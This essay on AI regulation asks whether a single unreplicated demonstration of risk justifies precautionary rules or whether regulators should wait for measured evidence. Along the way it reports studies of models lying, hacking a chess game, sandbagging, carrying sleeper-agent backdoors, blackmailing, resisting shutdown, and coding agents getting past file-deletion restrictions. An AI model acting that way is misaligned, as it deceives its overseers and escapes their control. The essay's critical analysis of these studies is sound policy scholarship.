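# Precaution or Proof: Regulating AI on the Strength of Unreplicated Demonstrations

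## What a lone demonstration can show

The evidence dilemma is the choice policymakers face when artificial intelligence (AI) changes faster than researchers can measure its risks. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the science that governments called for at a 2023 summit in England, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain that acting too early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. The term comes from the first edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), whose key findings warned that if capabilities leap suddenly, waiting could make mitigation impossible. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) quoted that passage later the same year. In July 2026, the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI put the point more bluntly in its *Preliminary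 Report*, writing that clear evidence may arrive only after the chance to use it has gone.

Deciding whether to regulate is hardest when the only evidence is a lone demonstration, which is a report from one test, team or training run that an AI system can do or has done something harmful, and which others have not yet reproduced. People who hold the precautionary view think that a credible possibility of grave harm can justify regulation before anyone has measured the risk. People who hold the evidence-threshold view think that costly or binding regulation should wait until researchers have replicated the risk and quantified it to a stated standard. A lone demonstration is usually evidence for a much narrower claim than the one in the headlines, though the two camps often argue about whether it counts as evidence at all.

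### Four claims of rising strength

In a hypothetical test, a team connects a model to a copy of the software that runs a small town's water pumps and asks it to switch off the low-pressure alarm and erase the log entry. The model does both. The team publishes the transcript, and newspapers report that AI can attack the water supply.

The weakest claim the team could make is that the behaviour is possible. One accurate transcript establishes this, even if later attempts to repeat the result fail. Some researchers claim no more than that. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), a critique from the UK government's AI Security Institute, cites a test in which a model traded shares on an insider tip and then lied about it. The researchers who ran the test called the single example an "existence proof" and drew no conclusion about how likely the behaviour was.

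Even a claim that a model can do something needs an account of how much help the model had. OpenAI's safety document for GPT-4 includes the famous story of the model trying to hire a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA (a test that websites use to block bots) and pretending to be blind. Summerfield and colleagues point out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit, and that a researcher did the browsing because the model could not. The episode shows only that GPT-4 could produce the lie, after prompts that OpenAI has not published.

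A stronger claim is that the behaviour occurs at some rate under stated conditions. Suppose the water team runs its scenario 200 times and the model disables the alarm in six of them. That is a rate of 3%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1% to 6%. One success in one attempt is compatible with any rate from about 2.5% to 100%. If the team made 200 attempts and published only the one that worked, the best estimate is 0.5%. Readers can therefore infer almost nothing about frequency from a transcript unless they know how many attempts were made. The rate also depends on what counts as a success. In a study of chess-playing models, OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games and DeepSeek R1 in 8%, but Summerfield and colleagues object that the study's definition of a "hack" also included unexpected moves, which may just be bad ones.

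The claim that the behaviour causes harm at some rate in real use is stronger still, and the laboratory figure is only one of the numbers needed to estimate that rate. Suppose ten people a year try the trick on real waterworks and each makes twenty attempts. At 3% an attempt, each has about a 46% chance of silencing the alarm at least once, so a low rate per attempt gives little comfort when attackers can retry. Suppose also that only one waterworks in fifty lacks a second alarm or an alert operator. The expected harm is then 10 × 0.46 × 0.02, or about 0.09 incidents a year, which is roughly one every eleven years. Only the 3% came from the test, and even that figure might not hold outside it. Real policy questions run into the same problem. Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé (2026), in *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, observe that we may know AI systems can assist with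 certain cyber tasks and still be unable to estimate how much more frequent or severe cyberattacks will become.

The hardest claim to support is that the system adds to the harm that existing tools already allow, an addition called marginal risk. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) studied open models, whose trained parameters (the "weights") anyone can download. They defined marginal risk as the extent to which these models increase the risk of deliberate misuse beyond closed models or older technology such as web search. They surveyed seven kinds of misuse and found that past studies mostly had not assessed it. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) estimates the risk without language models, largely from historical rates, and subtracts it from the estimated risk with them.

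In the water example, suppose the same ten people would succeed 40% of the time with ordinary hacking tools. The baseline is then 0.08 incidents a year, and the model adds about 0.01, or one extra incident about every ninety years. The transcript would be identical if the model also brought in forty people who could not have succeeded without it, but the total would then rise to 0.46 incidents a year and the model would add 0.38, more than one extra incident every three years.

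Stating marginal risk as a percentage increase can mislead. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends absolute figures, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. Choosing a baseline is harder. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), some developers compare a new model with human performance, some with an earlier state of the world, and others with their own last model or a competitor's. If a competitor's model could already silence the pump alarm last year, the new one adds nothing compared with that model, though it may add a great deal to what people could do in 2022. Each model in a series can pass such a comparison while the total risk climbs, which critics call the "boiling frog" problem. Some feared harms, such as an AI system slipping out of human control, have no baseline because no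 older tool could cause them, so their marginal risk equals their total risk.

### Kinds of replication

Replication means obtaining a result again, and people use the word for several activities that answer different questions.

The easiest way to replicate a demonstration is to sample the same model again. Language models choose their words partly at random, so one prompt can produce different outputs on different runs. The water team got its 3% by repeated sampling, which supports a claim about how often that model produces a result with that prompt and those tools. It doesn't support a claim about the next model, or about the same model trained again from scratch.

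To learn how much chance in training affects a result, a team has to repeat the training with another random seed, the number that fixes chance elements such as the order of the data. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) tested this by giving existing models further training on new data, five times for each pairing of model and dataset, changing only the seed. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model had a harmfulness score of 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another. The direction of the effect was more consistent than the exact scores, as further training did not lower the score for any of the four models tested. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), which studied language ability rather than safety, found that results varied between training runs roughly twice as much as suggested by the usual error bar, which reflects only sampling.

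The importance of testing more than one training run depends on what a regulator wants to regulate. A regulator concerned about one released model does not need results from other random seeds, because the public is using that model. A single run is not enough for a regulator concerned about a training method, because it cannot show whether the method produces the behaviour nine times in ten or hardly ever.

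An independent team guards against mistakes and hints that the original team cannot see in its own work. Summerfield and colleagues draw a comparison with research on ape language in the 1970s. The psychologist Herb Terrace, who had hoped to show that a chimpanzee could learn to sign, recorded every session and discovered that the trainers were unconsciously prompting the signs. When outsiders run the same test and get the same result, they strengthen both the possibility claim and the rate claim. But they do not remove a flaw in the scenario itself, since both teams used it.

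Varying the test can show whether a result depends on its particular setup. Many studies of misbehaviour give a model two conflicting instructions, such as finishing a task at all costs and shutting down, and then report that it sometimes resists shutdown. Summerfield and colleagues suggest testing the same conflict in a harmless setting, by telling the model to recommend one dessert and also telling it that another is better. If it wavers there too, the finding is about contradictory instructions. The water team could replace the pumps with an office heating system, or drop the request to erase the log. A behaviour that persists across such changes is more likely to have what Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Claims About AI*, call external validity, meaning that the result carries over to other settings. This is as close as laboratory work gets to a claim about real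 use. Counting actual harm requires records from outside the laboratory, and measuring marginal risk requires a comparison with people who have only the older tools.

A failed replication should lower confidence in estimates of how often a behaviour occurs, but it does not show that the original event never happened. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real deployment, so a model may behave well the second time because it has recognised the test. They also cite evidence that the results of red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker, vary with the make-up of the team, the number of attack rounds and the tools available.

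A single test in which a model behaved well is also a lone result, and it deserves the same suspicion. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that safety findings should stay provisional until hostile outside teams have tried to disprove them, because a false sense of security could be catastrophic.

### Why frontier results go unrepeated

Independent replication is uncommon across AI research, which *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* attributes partly to weak incentives to overturn published work. Replication is even harder with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time.

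Money is one obstacle to replication. Bengio and colleagues call independent replication "cost-prohibitive" and put the cost of developing a leading system at hundreds of millions of dollars. Costs have grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, they write, a pace that would take the largest training runs past $1 billion by 2027. The final run is only part of the cost. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which the final runs for released models took about $500 million. An outsider who already knew how a model was trained could skip much of the other spending, but outsiders rarely know this. The sums have since grown. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the third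 quarter of 2026 alone.

Almost nobody repeats a frontier training run because it is so expensive. Simpler checks, such as sampling a model a few hundred times, are cheap by comparison, but they go undone because outsiders lack access. According to Bengio and colleagues, leading companies have internal systems more capable than anything they offer the public, and they usually limit what they disclose about training data. If the alarming behaviour appeared in an internal model, only the developer can look for it again.

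Kapoor and colleagues complain that companies also regularly retire closed models, which leaves later researchers with nothing to test. Teams withhold methods too, sometimes for good reason. Publishing a jailbreak, meaning a way of getting a model to give output its safeguards are meant to block, lets scientists replicate the result but also shows everyone else how to get that output. This is awkward for policy, because the more dangerous a demonstration looks, the stronger the case for hiding the details others would need to check it.

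Despite their criticism, Summerfield and colleagues credit researchers in this field with high standards for releasing code and data. Bengio and colleagues expect that better open models will let more people study highly capable systems.

### Behaviour trained in and behaviour found

A legislator might ask how a behaviour got into the model before asking whether the result will replicate. Sometimes researchers put it there, as in the "sleeper agent" work, where they trained models to misbehave on a cue and then tested whether safety training would remove the behaviour. This is a legitimate experiment, but it shows only that standard methods might fail to remove such a behaviour if a model ever acquired it. That can justify work on better detection. Neither the experiment nor any number of successful replications can show how often models acquire the behaviour without such training.

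Instructions can produce misconduct in a model, as training can. In one well-known study of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, researchers told models to give wrong answers to questions about hazardous topics, and the models did. Summerfield and colleagues reply that the study does not rule out that the models were simply following instructions. They distinguish capability, what a system can do, from propensity, what it tends to do when nobody has told it to. Trained-in and instructed behaviour is evidence of capability. Scenarios that only push a model towards misconduct are harder to classify. One example is the test in which a model blackmailed an employee, since the test's designers had closed off other ways for the model to reach its goal.

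Behaviour that turns up in ordinary use is better evidence of propensity. For *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) collected more than 183,000 transcripts posted on the social network X. They identified 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026 that involved scheming (the covert pursuit of goals the developer or user did not intend) or related conduct. Some coding agents, for example, got around restrictions on deleting files and destroyed important ones, but the researchers found no catastrophic incidents. Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold over the period, while posts discussing scheming rose 1.7-fold, so more discussion alone does not seem to explain the increase.

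The study shows that scheming happens outside laboratories and sometimes does damage, but how often it happens per million uses remains unknown. Dividing 698 by 183,000 would not give that rate, because the researchers searched for posts with suspicious keywords and nobody knows how many uneventful conversations people never posted.

### From a reporting duty to a ban

Governments can respond to a lone demonstration in many ways, which differ enormously in cost. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in the UK's approach, including mandatory incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers, a legal power to access models, independent verification of developers' safety claims, safety evidence before release, and a power to stop. The first *International AI Safety Report* also describes schemes in which new evidence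 of a risk triggers a specific mitigation. Some of these responses are process rules, which govern how developers work. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) favours such rules as a way to gather evidence for later decisions. Substantive rules, such as a ban or a licence condition, govern what developers may build or release.

In the water town case, a duty to report similar incidents would mean some unnecessary paperwork for the developer if the transcript turned out to be a fluke. Compulsory access for outside testers would be a greater burden, but it would also help settle whether the transcript was a fluke. A ban would take the model away from every hospital and software firm that uses it, based on one afternoon's work by one team. Someone who holds the evidence-threshold view would want a measured rate of harm, preferably a marginal one, before supporting a ban. Someone who holds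 the precautionary view would answer that if the harm is grave enough, the possibility alone can justify going a good way towards one.

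## The precautionary argument

The case for acting on a possibility rests on the precautionary principle, often shortened to "better safe than sorry". German environmental policy adopted an early form of it in the mid-1970s, and it has since spread through international law. Its supporters want to avoid another disaster like asbestos. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* recounts that regulators often disregarded possible harms because nobody had proved the causal link, and that the proof often came too late to prevent severe damage.

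### Three versions of the principle

The most quoted wording of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Under it, states facing "threats of serious or irreversible damage" should not treat "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation". A government can still decline to act because the measure costs too much or the damage would be minor.

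In January 1998, 32 scientists, philosophers, lawyers and activists met at Wingspread, the Johnson Foundation's headquarters in Wisconsin, and agreed on a much stronger version of the principle. In their statement, which appears in the Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), they called for precautionary measures against threats to health or the environment "even if some cause and effect relationships are not fully established scientifically", and for the proponent of an activity, "rather than the public", to carry the burden of proof. They did not require the harm to be serious or the measures to be cost-effective.

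People who invoke the precautionary principle may mean that uncertainty is no excuse for inaction, that uncertainty justifies action, or that the developer must prove safety. In the water town case, one team got a model to silence a pump alarm and erase the log, and nobody has repeated the result. An official who thinks uncertainty is no excuse cannot dismiss the transcript merely because it is unreplicated, but may still decide that a fix is too expensive. An official who thinks uncertainty justifies action may order the developer to block such requests now. If the developer must prove safety, the model stays out of waterworks until the developer does so, and the transcript hardly matters because the duty would exist even if nobody had run the test. Lone demonstrations matter most to people who hold that uncertainty justifies action, because they need some evidence of a possible harm before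 they can act on it.

The weak version of the precautionary principle holds that a lack of decisive evidence should not block regulation. Even the principle's best-known critic, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, finds this sensible, but in *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002) he calls it trivial because everyone already complies with it. The philosopher Daniel Steel disagrees that it is trivial, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Cost-benefit analysis needs numerical probabilities, so a regulator who relies on it alone can do nothing about a threat that nobody has quantified. Anyone who accepts the weak version therefore needs another way to decide what to do about such threats.

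Not everyone in AI policy takes a precautionary approach. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025), an international-law article, cites the legal scholar John McGinnis, who would postpone any regulation aimed at AI's threat to human existence until regulators know more.

Developers required to prove safety would have to reach a set threshold of proof, not certainty, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. It therefore treats as a misconception the objection that the requirement would halt all progress. Regulators would have to decide where to set the threshold. A practical argument for the requirement is that if a product counts as safe until somebody shows otherwise, its maker has a reason not to look for problems. Druzin and colleagues think AI developers should carry the burden of proof, but concede that this reading of the precautionary principle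 lacks sufficient international support. In 2010 the International Court of Justice declined to reverse the burden in a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over pulp mills on a shared river.

### Harm, knowledge and remedy

The philosophers Per Sandin and Neil Manson pointed out that most formulations of the precautionary principle share the same three parts, which Steel calls a tripod: a harm condition, a knowledge condition and a recommended precaution. If a threat meets both conditions, the precaution should follow. The knowledge condition sets how well supported a threat must be before precaution applies, so people who argue over whether one demonstration is "enough" are arguing about this condition.

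In the philosopher David Resnik's short version of the precautionary principle, people should take reasonable measures against threats that are plausible and serious. Steel prefers a method for building a version to suit each case. The regulator first picks a safety target and counts any failure to meet it as the harm. The regulator then adopts the least demanding knowledge condition that gives consistent advice, meaning that the rule must not also advise against the precaution it recommends. From the measures that meet these requirements, the regulator chooses the cheapest.

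| Version | Harm condition | Knowledge condition | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Nations, Rio | Serious or irreversible damage | Less than full scientific certainty; no minimum given | Cost-effective measures |
| Science and Environmental Health Network, Wingspread | Any threat to health or the environment | Cause and effect not fully established; no minimum given | Precautionary measures, with the burden of proof on the proponent |
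| Resnik | Serious threat | Scientific arguments make the threat plausible | Reasonable measures |
| Steel | Failure to meet a chosen safety target | The least demanding that gives consistent advice | The cheapest measure that passes |

The Rio and Wingspread texts limit how much evidence a regulator may demand before acting, but they set no minimum. Resnik's minimum is plausibility, which scientists can support by analogy, by precedent, or by showing that a hypothesis fits what they already know. Resnik allows that we might accept a threat as plausible and still think it almost impossible that it will happen.

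The minimum evidence a regulator needs should depend on the remedy. Alan Randall, an economist who has written extensively on the precautionary principle, would accept weaker evidence for a remedy that is likely to produce more evidence. By that reasoning, a regulator could order the developer to rerun the water test 200 times on the basis of one transcript, but would need much more evidence to order the model off the market.

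A low floor for evidence doesn't require regulators to exaggerate it. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who defends the precautionary principle, argues that regulators should look at the same evidence as scientists and judge its strength in the same way, differing only in how much they need before they act. A precautionary official can therefore agree with a sceptic that the water transcript is weak evidence and still act on it. Hansson's approach avoids an objection to the German philosopher Hans Jonas, who proposed giving gloomy forecasts more weight than hopeful ones. Critics replied that people who discount evidence on one side will end up with distorted beliefs.

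### From a demonstration to a rule

Someone who wants to regulate on the strength of a lone demonstration needs four premises:

1. The harm would be catastrophic and hard to reverse.
2. The demonstration shows a real route to that harm.
3. Nobody can measure the probability of the harm before it occurs.
4. An affordable measure would reduce the probability or the damage.

The argument concludes that the government should adopt the measure now. The demonstration is meant only to meet the knowledge condition, by providing evidence that the threat is more than a possibility. It doesn't have to show how often the behaviour occurs, so the common complaint that a demonstration gives no frequency doesn't weaken the argument. The argument is vulnerable to the complaint that the demonstration is an artefact, because a researcher did the hard part or the model was only following instructions. If that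 complaint is right, the demonstration hasn't shown the route at all.

**Catastrophe.** The water town example does not meet this premise, because a town that loses water pressure for a day recovers. The premise requires a harm more like a poisoned city or a loss of human control over AI. Druzin and colleagues argue that we may get only one chance to prevent a loss of control, because a system that had escaped could not be recaptured. They cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of the AI researchers who responded thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century as bad as all-out nuclear war. The survey shows how worried those researchers were, but little about how such a catastrophe would happen.

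The case for precaution depends on whether a decision can be reversed, as well as on how severe the harm could be. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that people who expect to learn more later should place extra value on reversible options. This favours holding back the release of a model's weights, since a government can lift a hold later but nobody can recall downloaded copies. It can also favour going ahead, because if a medical model would save lives, lifting a two-year hold would not help the patients who died during it.

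Most demonstrations cover only one step on the route to a harm. An attacker who wanted to hurt the water town would have to get into the control network, silence the alarm, interfere with the pumps and keep the operators from noticing. The team gave the model its access and tested only the alarm and the log. Advocates can fill in the other steps from ordinary knowledge, such as past break-ins at other utilities, because precedent and analogy count towards plausibility under Resnik's test. But the whole route is then only as well supported as its weakest step, and it has to end at the harm named in the first premise. Advocates can easily make the mistake of treating evidence that a model can silence an alarm as evidence that it can poison a reservoir.

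The gap is wider when researchers trained the behaviour into the model, as in the sleeper-agent experiments, because those experiments don't show that the behaviour would arise without such training.

Decision theorists speak of risk when they can put probabilities on the outcomes, uncertainty when they know the outcomes but not the probabilities, and ignorance when they do not know all the outcomes. Loss of control over an advanced AI system is at best a case of uncertainty. Randall points out that ordinary risk management relies on the law of large numbers, which works for car accidents but is little use for a catastrophe that can happen only once.

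In the water town example, much is unknown only because nobody has done the work to find out. The team could run its test 200 times, and the waterworks could say how many of them have a second alarm. When measurements are missing but possible, the precautionary argument supports a short hold and an order to make them. It supports a standing rule only when measurement is impossible, and advocates often treat a missing measurement as an impossible one.

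Even then, regulators usually have a rough idea of how likely a harm is, and they should use it without presenting it as a precise figure. Hansson uses the term "tuxedo fallacy" for treating unknown probabilities as if they were known, like the odds in a casino.

There is often less evidence that a remedy will work than that the threat is real. If a competitor's model can also disable a waterworks alarm, withdrawing the tested model inconveniences its users without making the town safer. Requiring a second alarm at every waterworks might do more good, and would also protect against attackers who don't use AI. Resnik considers a response reasonable when it is effective, proportionate to the threat, realistic, cost-effective and consistent with how we treat other threats. An order to repeat the test or report similar incidents easily meets these criteria. A ban might meet them too, but one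 transcript isn't enough to show that it does.

If all four premises hold, a regulator has a good reason to do something. But the premises do not rule out that the measure will create a danger of its own, and Sunstein's main objection starts from this possibility.

### Danger on both sides

Sunstein (2002), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, argues that the strong version of the principle, which would regulate even without evidence that harm is likely, gives no guidance because regulation carries risks too. Applied evenly, it would forbid regulation, inaction and "every step in between". Suppose the government withdraws the water model. Some of the towns that used it to find leaks and failing pumps will now miss a few, and somebody may fall ill as a result. Because the strong version applies even to unproven threats to human health, it would forbid the withdrawal too.

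Sunstein thinks many people find the principle helpful because they look at only some of the risks, and he points to habits of mind that psychologists have documented. People feel losses more than missed gains, neglect probability when an outcome is frightening, and worry about dangers that come easily to mind, which is why air travel gets more attention than heat waves. A lone demonstration is especially likely to trigger these habits, because it is much easier to picture a machine switching off an alarm and deleting the evidence than to picture a leak the machine would have found.

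Defenders reply that few of them hold the principle Sunstein attacks. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the paralysis depends on two assumptions, that any risk at all triggers precaution and that the risks of acting and not acting are about equal. Most versions require a serious threat, so a few missed leaks would not count. Steel's consistency test deals with the remaining cases by rejecting any version that would also forbid the precaution it recommends. Steel also examined past examples of supposedly excessive precaution and found that many involved no regulation, and most of the rest involved something mild, such as a warning label on saccharin.

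The philosopher Stephen Gardiner answers Sunstein by narrowing the principle. He begins with maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Maximin fails as a general rule. Someone following it would choose an option worth 7 or 6 over one worth 15 or 5, because 6 is more than 5, even if the 15 is 99% likely. Gardiner, borrowing from John Rawls, therefore allows maximin only under four conditions: the decision-makers have no reliable probabilities, they care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees, the options they reject have unacceptable outcomes, and the outcomes they consider are realistic.

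A lone demonstration is evidence mainly about whether the outcome is realistic. It does not show that people care little about the gains they give up, which is the hardest requirement to meet in AI policy. Druzin and colleagues write that AI promises benefits too great for us to forgo its development. Someone who believes this cannot use Gardiner's principle to stop development, because that would give up large gains above the guaranteed minimum. They can still use it to support a rule that gives up little, such as holding back one risky feature or requiring tests before release. So Gardiner's version may justify strong measures against a narrow activity and modest measures against AI in general, but it does not support a general ban.

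Maximin also fails when both options have an unacceptable worst case. Opponents of AI regulation may say that delay could hand the technology to a hostile state. If that outcome is realistic, maximin gives no reason to prefer either option.

Sunstein later proposed a precautionary principle for the cases that worry advocates most. *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2006) accepts that guarding against worst cases makes sense when catastrophe is possible. Sunstein argues that people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses, and that politicians put off precautions that cost money now and pay off in the distant future. He also relies on the distinction between risk and uncertainty, since some catastrophes cannot be assigned probabilities. In such cases, as Druzin and colleagues note, he wants a large margin of safety and asks regulators to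 find the cheapest way of achieving it. They fairly observe that people who oppose any precaution against AI catastrophe therefore cannot easily cite him for support.

The paralysis objection is strong against anyone who wants to withdraw a model because of one alarming transcript about a local harm. It is much weaker when the harm would be catastrophic, the measure imposes little burden, and nobody can name a comparable catastrophe that the measure might cause.

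### Too many possibilities

It is easy to name a comparable catastrophe if bare possibilities count. Hansson objects that such possibilities are endless, and that for every one that favours a precaution, someone can invent another that opposes it. Your favourite food may have an undiscovered long-term health effect, but so may everything you could eat instead. A vaccine could just as conceivably prevent a disorder as cause it. Hansson concludes that a threat should trigger precaution only if scientific evidence specific to that threat makes it more plausible than the alternatives that would lead us to act differently.

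Without such a threshold, the precautionary principle has absurd results. The philosopher Martin Peterson has formulated a version that rules out any option with a non-zero probability of a sufficiently terrible outcome. Taken literally, it would leave a government with no options, since releasing a powerful model and banning it both carry some tiny chance of disaster.

A single demonstration clearly meets Hansson's minimum standard in one respect. Before the water test, "AI might attack the pumps" had no more support than "AI might save the pumps". The test produced a transcript about a particular model and a particular alarm, which is specific evidence for the first claim, however weak.

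Whether an unreplicated demonstration justifies regulation depends on how easily someone could produce evidence for the opposite conclusion. Many AI abilities are useful for both attack and defence. A model that can switch off an alarm can probably also help an engineer find out why the alarm can be switched off, and a rival team could quickly publish a transcript showing this. The regulator would then have to ask whether attackers or defenders gain more, which neither demonstration would show. Misbehaviour is different because good behaviour in one test brings no benefit that offsets the danger of bad behaviour in another. If a model resists shutdown in one test and complies in a second, the second result does not cancel the first.

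A laboratory that tries enough scenarios will probably find something alarming, so acting on any demonstration is almost the same as acting on any possibility. A sensible knowledge condition would therefore take into account how many attempts the team made, how much help the model had, and whether the result is stronger evidence of the feared harm than of its opposite. The original team can provide most of this information from its own records, long before anyone replicates the result.

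### What recent papers accept as enough

Some scholars have begun to apply the principle to AI directly, and they set the floor in quite different places.

Druzin and colleagues argue that the precautionary principle and the right to life in human rights law give states a legal duty to address the risk of human extinction from AI. They treat experts' worry as sufficient support, writing that because many leading researchers fear a threat to humanity, "the level of alarm meets the threshold" of serious or irreversible damage. This standard doesn't require a demonstration, though one from a respected team would presumably help.

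In the precautionary argument, alarm takes the place of evidence that the harm would be terrible, which few people dispute, and that it is plausible, which many do. Expert opinion can support plausibility, but how strongly depends on the experts' reasons. If a thousand researchers base their opinion on the same transcript, their agreement adds little to the evidence in the transcript itself.

The rulings they cite are more careful. In 2011 the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held that states' duty of care applies where scientific evidence is insufficient but there are "plausible indications of potential risks". In trade disputes over hormones in beef and over asbestos, the appeals body of the World Trade Organization (WTO) held that a government may rely in good faith on a minority scientific opinion if it comes from "qualified and respected" sources. The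 European Union's highest court has accepted restrictions where studies are insufficient, inconclusive or imprecise, provided that real harm to public health remains likely if the risk materialises.

A single careful demonstration could satisfy the first two tests. Plausible indications do not have to be replicated, and one qualified team can hold a divergent opinion. The European test is slightly harder to meet, because the court's wording implies that somebody has tried to study the risk and failed to reach a conclusion.

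The trade and European rulings would help a country defend its restrictions on a foreign AI product, but they do not oblige any country to impose them. The duty that Druzin and colleagues want rests mainly on the seabed ruling and on human rights cases, and its legal basis is insecure. They acknowledge in their notes that a WTO panel observed in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised the principle as general international law, and that at least one scholar would confine it to the environment. The most useful rule they mention for a lone demonstration may be one on food and plant safety, which lets WTO members adopt measures "provisionally" when the evidence is insufficient, on the basis of whatever pertinent information they have.

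Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, come closer to addressing unrepeated tests. They treat AI as a complex system, like a financial market or a power grid, in which small failures can cascade. Regulators who wait for full information may therefore get it too late for it to be much use, as when borders close after a disease has spread. They suggest that policymakers may need to change AI safety standards in response to interim red-team results that indicate dangerous capabilities, before the final results arrive and well before anyone has established a probability.

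They reason that when a harm spreads quickly, the damage from delay often multiplies, while the burden of early action, such as extra safeguards, often grows at a steady rate. If a fault reached twice as many systems every week, a regulator who waited eight weeks would face 256 times as many affected systems, whereas imposing safeguards eight weeks early would cause eight weeks of inconvenience.

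This is a better argument than an appeal to alarm because it gives a way to tell which demonstrations deserve a quick response. Kolt and colleagues limit it to harms that are likely to spread swiftly and exponentially, and say that AI in closed or poorly connected settings probably poses less severe risks. We can learn about a model by testing it on a copy of one town's pump software, but we can't learn how many real pumps it can reach.

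Extra safeguards may be only a modest burden, but if thousands of hospitals, banks and waterworks have built a model into their systems, a sudden ban could disrupt one system after another, much as a fault would. The argument from complexity therefore favours early, light measures and is weaker for more restrictive ones. Before choosing a measure, a regulator needs to know where the model is in use. It can ask the developer for a list of customers, which should take less time than a replication.

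## The evidence-threshold argument

Many people who want regulators to wait for better evidence accept that AI could do serious harm, but object to expensive rules against harms nobody has measured. Their argument has four premises: regulation is costly and hard to undo; researchers and journalists pick out striking results, often without a comparison that would show what the results mean; a proportionate response depends on how much risk AI adds; and adequate evidence will arrive in time. If all four are true, a legislator who reads the water town transcript should pay for more tests and pass no new law yet.

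### How much evidence, and for which rules

In September 2024, the month California's governor vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047, seventeen researchers published a short statement, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024). It argued that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence of the risks "should meet a high evidentiary standard". It defined neither phrase. A ban on releasing a model is presumably highly committal and a duty to report incidents presumably is not, but readers have to guess whether a licence or a compulsory test would count.

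The rest of the statement is less restrictive than that sentence suggests. Bommasani and colleagues expected much riskier models in the near future and wanted an early-warning system as soon as possible. They proposed a blueprint matching conditions to policy responses, and their examples of conditions included specific model capabilities as well as demonstrated harms. A laboratory finding could therefore trigger a response before anyone got hurt, though they did not say how many times researchers would have to reproduce it.

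All seventeen returned to the subject in the journal Science in July 2025, with three new co-authors. They wrote that policymakers should not wait idly when evidence is thin, because policy can help produce evidence faster, for example by protecting outsiders who test models. They also pointed out that fields differ in what they count as evidence. Health policy relies on randomised trials and observational data, while economic policy also draws on theory and forecasts. The water transcript would barely count as evidence in health policy, but an economist could use it as one input to a forecast.

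Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) who campaigned against SB 1047, proposes a stricter test. In *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst*, Casado (2024) argues that lawmakers should depart from existing regulation only "once we understand the marginal risks" of AI compared with other computer systems. He presents this as the position of leading academics, but the seventeen researchers asked for strong evidence only for highly committal rules, while his test would apply to any new kind of rule, however light. a16z's *To Regulate AI Effectively, Focus on How It's Used* similarly proposes that existing criminal and consumer law should cover most misuse of AI and that any new law should clearly define the marginal risk it addresses.

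Casado also uses "marginal risk" in an unusual sense, to mean a new class of risk that requires a fundamental change in policy. A model that led forty new attackers to target the waterworks would pose a large marginal risk under the ordinary definition, but it might pose none under Casado's, because breaking into a utility's computers is an old crime. A lawmaker who agrees to wait for evidence of marginal risk should find out which definition the other person is using.

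The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan, who signed the 2024 statement, and Sayash Kapoor argue in their essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should not base policy on estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. Insurers can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, and astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids by combining physics with records of small impacts. But extinction by AI has no close precedent and no reliable theory behind it, so forecasters have to guess. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, AI experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the middle half of their estimates ran from 0.25% to 12%. The median among specialist forecasters was 0.38%.

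A good track record doesn't show whose estimate of a rare disaster to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, one of whom reports it exactly while the other never goes below 1%. Under a common scoring rule, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to tell them apart confidently, so a habit of exaggerating rare disasters could go unnoticed indefinitely. They also argue that a liberal state owes people an explanation they could accept before it restricts what they do, so whoever wants the restriction must justify the estimate behind it.

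This argument is also a problem for the evidence-threshold view. A government that acts only on risks that have been quantified, and accepts that this one cannot be, will never act on it. Narayanan and Kapoor avoid that result by recommending policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. A reader who commented on the essay raised a harder objection, that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor cannot be confident in their claim that restricting AI development would probably increase it.

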